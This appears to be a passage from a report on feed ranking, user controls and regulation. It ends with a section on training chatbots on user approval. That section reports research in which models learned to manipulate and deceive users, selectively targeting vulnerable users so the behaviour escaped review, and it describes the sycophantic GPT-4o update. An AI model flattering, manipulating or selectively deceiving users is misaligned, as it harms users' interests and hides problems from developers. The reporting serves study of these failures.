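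One published formula comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the field experiment on three platforms mentioned earlier. It uses language models from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to rate the text of each post or comment:

score = constructive − ½ × manipulative − ½ × toxic

The constructive part averages ratings for six traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The manipulative part covers traits such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and the toxic part covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A nurse's calm account of a strike might rate 0.5 on the constructive part, 0.1 on the manipulative part and 0 on the toxic part, for a score of 0.45. A better argued but insulting reply might rate 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, for a score of 0.10. The nurse's account ranks above the reply regardless of how many people are likely to respond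 to the insult.

Such ratings can measure the wrong thing. The researchers planned to include a seventh constructive trait, nuance, but dropped it because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform rewarded nuance measured this way, creators who learned this could earn the reward just by writing more. The researchers also dropped ratings for profanity and sexual content, which flagged too many constructive posts.

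Most platforms give quality scores substantial weight. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues believed that many of these scores raise retention, and many said that posts likely to attract engagement tend to be lower in quality, especially on politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

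Outsiders find this relationship hard to measure because they see only the posts that passed the ranking. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are good, and the two qualities are unrelated. If a feed hides only the posts that are neither, all the dull posts in it are good, but only half the engaging ones are. An auditor would conclude that engaging posts are worse, although the ranking alone produced the pattern.

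### Why short tests mislead

The results of the YouTube and Facebook tests described earlier reversed over time. YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time looked harmful at first but beneficial later, and its demotion of tabloid-style videos followed the same pattern within three months. When Facebook removed quality terms for a holdout group, the early results looked good, but after two years they looked worse than if the terms had stayed. The largest effect in that group came from switching off the terms that demote clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

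A small increase in the number of people who leave could produce such reversals. In an invented example, clickbait raises views by 0.5% for each person who stays, but it also raises the share of users who leave each month from 1% to 1.05%.

| Months since the change | Remaining users | Views per user | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05% | +0.5% | +0.45% |
| 10 | −0.5% | +0.5% | About 0 |
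| 24 | −1.2% | +0.5% | −0.7% |

All figures compare a group that gets clickbait with one that does not. In the first month, the difference is five users in 10,000, which a two-week launch test would easily miss. The extra views appear immediately and for everybody.

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether this happened. YouTube recovered within three months, which looks rather fast for an effect that depends on people slowly giving up on the site, and viewers may simply have found other videos to watch. Facebook's users may have stayed but learned to distrust headlines. A holdout also doesn't measure how creators would respond, because they make content for the feed most people see. If clickbait were no longer rewarded in any feed, creators would make less of it, and the benefit could be larger than the holdout suggests.

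### What chronological feeds show

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users assigned to chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. This suggests that engagement ranking does more than exploit impulses. If that were all it did, people should return more often without it, because in the session model a less moreish feed of equally good content shortens sessions but gives users more reason to open the app.

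Short tests can mislead in this direction as well. When Facebook tested a semi-chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment described earlier, time spent averaged 20% lower over three months.

The fall in retention is the best evidence for engagement ranking, because retention does not depend on how long people stay on each visit. It suggests that the ranked feed gives people something they value, such as seeing a friend's news without scrolling past dozens of newspaper posts. Habit could explain part of the fall, since people who use a feed less may lose the habit of returning to it.

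Chronological feeds can also carry worse material. In the 2020 experiments, they raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher than other users.

However, the ordinary feeds in these experiments used quality terms as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters of their own. The experiments therefore did not compare chronological order with pure engagement ranking, and the quality terms may explain the ordinary feeds' cleaner content. A designer can conclude that removing the whole ranking system is likely to make users worse off in some way, but not how much of the benefit comes from predicting engagement.

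### Approval across groups

Another way to judge an item without asking each user is to check who likes it. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms measure how diverse an item's supporters are, and that platform staff commonly found greater diversity to be associated with higher quality. Ranking items this way is called bridging-based ranking, because it favours items that people on different sides of a divide like.

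In the simplest form of ranking by approval across groups, a platform calculates the share of each group that approves of a post and ranks posts by the lower share. Suppose 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning users see each of these posts.

| Post | Likes from the left | Likes from the right | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on a conservative senator | 300 | 20 | 320 | 2% |
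| A report on hospital waiting times | 120 | 100 | 220 | 10% |

The attack ranks first by likes, but the report ranks first by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. To match the report's score, the attack would need approval from five times as many people on the right, and more approval from the left would not raise its score. The calculation uses rates because the groups may differ in size, or a post may reach far more people on one side.

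X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. The system identifies what most divides the people rating a note, then favours notes that do well on both sides. Researchers at the company found that these notes scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments liked by a politically mixed group tended to be much higher quality than those that only one side liked.

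A good post can get a low score. For example, an accurate report of one party's corruption may please only the other party. The score also depends on which groups the platform compares. If left and right both enjoy jokes about a small religious minority, those jokes will score well unless the platform counts the minority as a separate group. Finally, the score does not measure what a particular user wants, so a person with no interest in politics gains little from political posts that Democrats and Republicans both approve of.

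### Five ranking systems in one experiment

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, tested quality scores and approval across groups on people's own feeds. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking systems that might benefit society, chose three of the entries with the help of expert judges, and added two systems of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts from Facebook, X or Reddit, sent them to the researchers' server, and displayed the altered list. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay.

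The five systems worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the constructive ratings alone.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the full quality formula given above.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
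- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

*Diverse Approval* is the closest test of approval across groups, but it used a language model to predict how an average member of each party would rate each post from 1 to 5. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings. A post needed a score of at least 3, so two 3s passed but a 5 and a 2 did not. The researchers did not systematically check the predictions against real people's opinions.

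The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through an American presidential election. The analysis covers the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and answered a survey, out of 17,095 who installed it. The main target was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. An index of this polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five systems, compared with the control group.

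The next table shows each system's effects. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| System | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
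| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The polarisation index includes a thermometer on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The average gap between the ratings was about 40 degrees, and the treatments narrowed it by 1.5. The researchers compare this with the gap's growth of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of change. But the thermometer result alone is significant only at the 10% level, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 3 degrees to no change. Participants seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither shift was significant by itself.

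People's reported experience of the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall, on an index of questions about whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* caused most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest in a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that more news about the other side may simply be "a downer". They also admit that they had not really tested the systems on users first.

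The experiment found no effect on well-being. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.03. Trust in other people rose slightly, but knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change detectably.

The paper's headline figures for use, presented as averages over all five systems, are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 0.20 on Reddit and a rise of 0.32 on X. They are almost identical to the figures for the two *Uprank Bridging* systems alone, and the paper does not explain why. The five separate estimates for X average only 0.13, so the 0.32 rise may be closer to the effect of the two systems that reorder posts than to the average effect of all five.

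The evidence for approval across groups is the weakest. *Diverse Approval* had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. The experiment could not reliably distinguish the systems, so these results do not show that ranking by approval across groups fails. The researchers also adjusted this system several times, and for its first two weeks a bug stopped it from working for people who reached X through the old twitter.com address.

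Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, by which time most had used an altered feed for three or four months. Treated and untreated people dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison is less likely to be biased. Because the extension could not change what participants saw on their phones, a full launch might have larger effects, particularly if creators adapted to it.

### How the results compare with earlier experiments

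*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) had already tested a browser extension that moved hostile political posts down the feed on X. After ten days, the gap on the thermometer had narrowed by 2.1 degrees. This shows that a quick effect is possible, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* suggests that a smaller one can last for months. The two studies differ in platform, method and timing, so comparing them cannot show whether the effect fades.

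Meta and academics ran experiments around the 2020 election with chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources and no political advertisements, and found no effect on polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers think the difference is due to content. Showing people fewer posts from their own side doesn't determine what they see instead, which may include insults from the other side. The challenge's systems looked for posts that were constructive, surprising or acceptable to both parties.

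The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues note that large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect. An effect of 0.027 is within that range. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

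Polarisation is also a strange measure of what an individual user wants. Milli and colleagues found that when people chose the tweets they wanted to see, they mostly removed the other party's. *Add News* did roughly the reverse, and people became less polarised but reported a slightly worse experience. A society may have good reason to accept a worse experience in return for less polarisation, as it does with speed limits for safety. But a company that makes this trade is doing more than correcting its guess about what the user would choose on reflection. Less hostile posts also wouldn't help the late-night user get to sleep.

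### Whether a company would adopt these targets

A profit-seeking platform has the clearest reason to pursue retention, because people who leave cannot see advertisements. Quality scores can help it retain users, and Cunningham and colleagues add that companies use them to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. But pursuing retention works against some users. If the late-night user's habit keeps her coming back every evening, a target based on return visits gives the company no reason to change her feed.

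Even where quality eventually benefits the company, the benefit may come too late for the people making the decision. In the clickbait example, the clickbait group's monthly views fall below the other group's after ten months, but its early gains are so large that its total views stay higher for more than a year and a half. A team with goals covering six to twelve months would look successful if it launched the clickbait. A company could correct this by keeping long holdouts and judging teams on them, but for two years it would have to give some users a feed it believed was worse.

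It is harder to persuade platforms to change their ranking for the benefit of society, because they bear the cost and everybody else gets most of the gain. The two systems that reduced polarisation most also cut time on Facebook by about 7%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. X looks more promising, because *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* raised time there by about 16%. That system also reduced polarisation and did not significantly worsen people's experience, but the surveys measured both across all three platforms together, so the effect of X's feed alone is unknown. The researchers conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already found the best combination of profit and public benefit. X's owners would have a commercial reason to repeat the test on phones. As with any other rise in engagement, the extra time would not show that users were better off.

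According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several of its organisers, rather than waiting for a large platform to volunteer, are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer feeds of this kind on Bluesky and other apps that share its underlying technology. Users will choose these feeds, which answers the objection that a company shouldn't adjust people's political feelings without asking them. But the people who choose a less hostile feed are probably not the ones most drawn to hostile posts.

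## Letting users correct the system themselves

A person who picks a feed on Bluesky gives the system a deliberate instruction. On ordinary platforms, many people try to instruct the system by changing what they click, skip and like. For example, someone may skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want fifty more like it.

### Acting for the next recommendation

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so participants' behaviour could not affect what played next. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Those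 told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those told about listening time rated 6.4. People who were told nothing new fell roughly halfway between.

Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general public's taste. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some listening pleasure to teach the system faster.

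Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that wouldn't easily explain why people told about listening time used the like button less than people told nothing, since their instructions never mentioned the button. A bigger difficulty is that information about the algorithm should have affected people most if they expected recommendations from it, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence of why.

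It is also unclear how common this is outside the laboratory. In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between them. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, of whom about 60 said they acted to shape their feeds. When asked about a private mode that recorded nothing, 28 said they would watch different things, such as videos they currently avoid because these would "clog" their feed. By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users to behave non-strategically. Participants in both surveys were people who do online tasks for money, and they may think about algorithms more than most.

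Even a modest amount of this behaviour makes a log harder to interpret. One participant in Cen and colleagues' study clicked "like" on a song he hated because he wanted more punk. The system would have recorded that he enjoyed the song, when he meant to influence which songs came next. A launch test can go wrong in the same way. If a new ranking increases likes, users may prefer it, or they may be working harder to correct it.

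Some people also act to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, for this reason. For example, some users campaign to boost authors they believe the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's model, such a campaign can improve recommendations for a neglected minority and raise total engagement, so a platform could mistake the protest for a sign that users are satisfied.

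Haupt and colleagues use a model to show how shaping one's own feed can harm people with minority tastes, even when the platform shares its users' interests. In an example with invented numbers, a fifth of listeners love folk music and enjoy half of the chart hits, while everyone else enjoys 90% of the hits. If everyone plays what they enjoy, a listener who plays a hit has a 12% chance of being a folk fan. Folk fans who worry about losing their folk recommendations may start skipping hits they like. Once they play only 10% of the hits, a listener who plays one has less than a 3% chance of being a folk fan. The folk fans miss songs they would have enjoyed, and any who still play the hits they like are now more likely to lose their folk recommendations.

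One remedy the paper proposes is that the platform promise to ignore what people do with widely liked content. Folk fans could then play hits without affecting their recommendations. The promise has to be credible, and the platform loses whatever it would have learned from those plays.

### What it takes to steer a feed

Someone with inconsistent preferences has a harder time shaping her feed, because she may plan to train it towards one kind of content but end up training it towards another by staying too long. Ali Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models this problem, building on the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, system 1 decides how long she stays, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep her engaged longest.

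One of the paper's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that the singer holds her for 10 minutes on average once she starts, and calm music for 4. If she accepts every recommendation, the platform will choose the singer. If she accepts the singer only a fraction f of the time, recommending the singer yields 10f minutes on average, and calm music becomes the platform's better choice only when

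10f < 4, or f < 0.4

She must therefore accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Accepting half the time would achieve nothing, since an average of 5 minutes is still more than 4. If the singer held her for 40 minutes, she would have to accept less than 10% of the time, so she has to resist stronger temptations more often.

She also gives up some benefit when she refuses. Suppose the singer is worth 3 to her, calm music 4, and a refused recommendation 0. If enough other listeners also prefer calm music, the platform will predict that people like her would refuse the singer, and it will start with calm music. If most listeners want the singer, it will start with the singer, and she has to refuse once to show that she is different. The table compares her total benefit from refusing once with her total from accepting everything.

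| Recommendations so far | Accepts everything | Refuses the singer once, then gets calm music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 28 |

Refusing pays only if she looks more than four recommendations ahead. Shirali calls this the critical horizon, and the general formula is

value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer were worth 3.8 to her, the horizon would be 20 recommendations, because each later gain would be so small. A listener who doesn't look as far ahead as the horizon accepts every recommendation, so the platform never has a reason to change.

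A signal that takes a little effort reduces the number of recommendations a user needs before she benefits from correcting the system. Suppose the app adds a "don't want this" button, and the effort of pressing it subtracts 0.2 from the value she gets. She can now press it whenever the singer comes up and still accept just under 40% of the singer's songs. The first recommendation is then worth about 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 = 1 to her, compared with 0 for an outright refusal, and she comes out ahead after three recommendations instead of four. The button lets her tell the platform what she wants while still enjoying some of the singer's songs.

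But she still has to keep to the 40% limit. If she pressed the button and then accepted the singer every time, a platform optimising only for her minutes would have the information about exactly what she wanted and recommend the singer anyway. A "not interested" button can correct a platform's misreading of its users, but it does much less when the platform has read them correctly and is optimising for the extra minutes.

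A real feed is probably harder to steer than the one in the model. The model's algorithm starts with information about how each type of user behaves, so one refusal can be enough, whereas a real system learns gradually from noisy data. In the model, system 2 also has full control over whether the user starts. On a feed that plays videos automatically, the video starts before she decides anything, so to refuse it she has to swipe away something that already has her attention.

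### The controls platforms offer

Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform found that prompts, more visible buttons and similar changes could raise that share as much as tenfold. The table summarises the evidence on five kinds of control, including experiments described earlier.

| Control | Use | Effect | Source |
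|---|---|---|---|
| "See less" and hide buttons | On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones | Ranking by predicted dislikes raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Topic and content settings | A few percent of users at most | Opting in or out may show what a user values better than engagement does | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Ranking by chosen values | Tested on volunteers | An order almost unrelated to the engagement ranking | *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* |
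| Wishes in the user's own words | Tested on volunteers | 48% preferred the feed built from an interview, 29% the baseline | *Social Media Feed Elicitation* |
| Time limits | 78% kept them when researchers encouraged it; about 25% of players used them in an online game | 16% less use in the encouraged group | Allcott and colleagues; Acland and Chow |

"See less" buttons are most useful when a platform learns from everyone's presses together. Facebook trained a model on the few dislikes it received, predicted dislikes for all users, and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%, which helped even people who had never pressed the button. For a user who does press it, the usual problem is that her other behaviour outweighs the press. If she rejects one video about dieting after watching twenty to the end, a system that learns mostly from viewing time has twenty signals that she wants more against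 one that she doesn't. Some people also report posts they merely disagree with in order to bury them, so platforms cap the influence of such signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

To use topic settings, people must find a menu and know in advance what they will want. Internal Meta documents from 2022, made public in a court case, reported that young users rarely changed their settings and felt overwhelmed by the notification settings. Topics are also too broad for some preferences. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want recipes but not weight-loss videos, and both may count as food.

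Ranking posts by values that users choose is more flexible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that uses a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, the user decides how much to amplify or reduce each value, and the system ranks posts by the weighted result. In one experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another, with 250, people set the weights themselves and watched their own Twitter feeds change.

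The new feeds differed greatly from the originals. Across 188 of them, the average rank correlation with the engagement feed was 0.06, meaning the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. However, people found it harder to tell which feed was theirs as they combined more values. This may be unavoidable, since a feed that promotes caring, novelty and achievement at once will look much like any other mixture, but people who cannot see what their settings do have little reason to maintain them.

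Users could write instructions to express wishes that no menu covers, such as "no hospital stories after a night shift, but keep my friends' photographs". Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought a language model might accept such requests, but called their own discussion speculative. They doubted that people who seldom press a button would write whole sentences, or that the model would know enough about each post to comply. The interview study suggests that people do have such wishes when prompted, but its participants had agreed to be interviewed.

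These controls change what a person sees, but the late-night user may already be happy with what she sees. Her problem is when to stop, which only time limits and breaks address directly. When they fail, it is usually because the person can dismiss them at the moment they are supposed to work. In the seven-day field study of short-video interruptions described earlier, a simple pop-up worked best. This suggests that a break need not be elaborate, but a week is too short to show whether people learn to dismiss it.

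### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some choice. It requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and, if they offer several ways of ranking, to make it easy to switch between them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. They must also assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed that does not use profiling, because the apps had been switching back to the one that does.

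The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has gone further with TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It found TikTok's time-management tools "easy to dismiss" and said parental controls require time and skill from parents. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender.

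On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about its "For You" feed. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal altogether.

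That would be a large change. Like the promise that Haupt and colleagues propose, it would let people watch a video without teaching the system to show them more like it. It might also lead them to use the buttons more. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, people rated nearly twice as many songs when they believed that ratings, rather than listening time, counted. People may use the buttons so little today partly because they believe the buttons do nothing.

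But people who never press anything would get a less personal feed, and in Haupt and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 100 users said they didn't change their habits in a private mode because they would lose personalisation. YouTube's experience with watch time suggests that it also has some value as evidence. A narrower remedy would be to show less of a harmful kind of video to the people who see the most of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users.

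TikTok disputes both findings. It called the February one "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The Commission relied partly on TikTok's internal data, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the button does.

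Neither finding is final. TikTok can inspect the file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that in the same proceedings the Commission issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July 2026, and that the part about advertising ended in December 2025, with TikTok making binding commitments. Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri* reports that in July the EU also asked Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

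American states have focused on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that use data about the user to select or rank posts, with exceptions for material the user has requested, such as posts from accounts they follow. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the act takes effect 180 days after the rules are finalised.

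California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, is similar and adds a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds, which a parent can change. Platforms must check users' ages from 1 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restriction on feeds stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

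Both state laws restrict feeds based on whether they use personal data, regardless of what they are designed to achieve. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would therefore face the same restriction as one ranked by predicted watch time, although the first may serve young users better. This makes the laws simpler to enforce, because a regulator can check what data a system uses more easily than what its users would want on reflection.

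### Who has to do the work

The main objection to user controls is that they leave the work to users when users are least able to do it. The late-night user would have to press "not interested" on a video she wants to watch, and obey a reminder she can dismiss with one tap. The listener in Shirali's model would have to refuse the singer most of the time while a company's algorithm waited for her to give in. Campaigners conclude that the basic design has to change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, hopes that the TikTok case will push platforms beyond "easy but ineffective quick fixes". Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that meaningful reform requires binding rules.

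Defenders of controls can reply that most of this work is avoidable, because a good default requires no action and a lasting setting requires only one. Defaults can have a large effect. In internal Meta figures from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from the same court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were alike, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting they were given, so their behaviour is weak evidence of which they preferred.

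The same figures show the limits of defaults, since 65% of users turned the counts back on. Many of them presumably liked seeing the counts, and a default they can reverse does them little harm. But if late-night users can lift a bedtime limit instantly, they may do so on exactly the nights it was meant for. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because changes took effect only the next day.

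Someone still has to choose the default, and a company that earns money from late-night viewing is poorly placed to do it. The company could instead ask each user once, in the daytime, whether autoplay should stop at eleven at night, and keep that answer until the user changes it. But a nurse who moves from day shifts to nights would have to remember to update the setting.

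## Training chatbots on approval and continued use

A chatbot could ask the nurse whether her shifts have changed, but whether it does depends on its training. Some developers reward chatbots for good ratings, emoji reactions and continued use, but a user may approve of a reply that she would reject on reflection. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

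### How a preference becomes a reward

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text. Developers then have it write replies, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. People cannot score every reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. They usually show someone two replies to the same message, record which one the person prefers, and fit the Bradley-Terry formula:

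P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two replies. Equal scores give each reply a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a woman walks out of her sister's birthday dinner after an argument and asks a chatbot whether she was right. The chatbot could reply that she was standing up for herself, or that she probably owes her sister an apology. If 70% of users in her position prefer the flattering reply, its score must exceed the candid reply's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the developer asks the same users again a week later, when they have calmed down, and only 35% prefer the flattering reply. At least half of the people who first chose flattery have changed their minds, and based on the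 later answers, the candid reply should score about 0.62 higher.

The formula has no term for when somebody chose. It treats each choice as a noisy sign of one stable preference, which is why *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* describes this kind of training as relying on consistent preferences. It therefore treats a reversal between immediate and delayed answers as random disagreement. If the developer pools equal numbers of immediate and delayed answers, the flattering reply wins 52.5% of comparisons and still scores 0.10 higher. If only one answer in a hundred is delayed, it scores 0.83 higher, almost the same as with no delayed answers.

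Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and β is the strength of that penalty. If the earlier version gives each of the two replies half the time, the flattering reply's share after ideal training depends on β as follows.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of flattering replies |
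|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

With a weak penalty, nearly everyone gets the flattering reply, including the 30% who never wanted it.

### Training on users' reactions

Many reward models learn from paid annotators, whose tastes may differ from users'. A developer can instead train a reward model on users' own reactions, for example to predict how likely each reply is to get a thumbs-up.

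Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behave appropriately with the rest, so a developer who read a small sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice.

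Later work at Meta used real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. Users do this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was associated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may leave more hearts and return more often.

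The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and compared them on live traffic.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

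A feed that maximises watch time keeps people for too long, whereas this chatbot's replies encouraged them to leave. Optimising for approval can therefore have the opposite effect to optimising for engagement, and a developer who replaces one with the other may only exchange one error for another. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have helped, because hearts were a poor guide to what made a good reply. The reward model already predicted them very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users left.

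### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

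The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

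The birthday dinner example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores the candid reply 0.5 higher, and the users' ratings score the flattering one 0.85 higher. The candid reply gets the higher total score as long as the ratings have less than about 0.59 times the weight of the main reward. Above that, the flattering reply does, even though neither the users nor the main reward has changed. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights or the separate effect of each change, so we cannot tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

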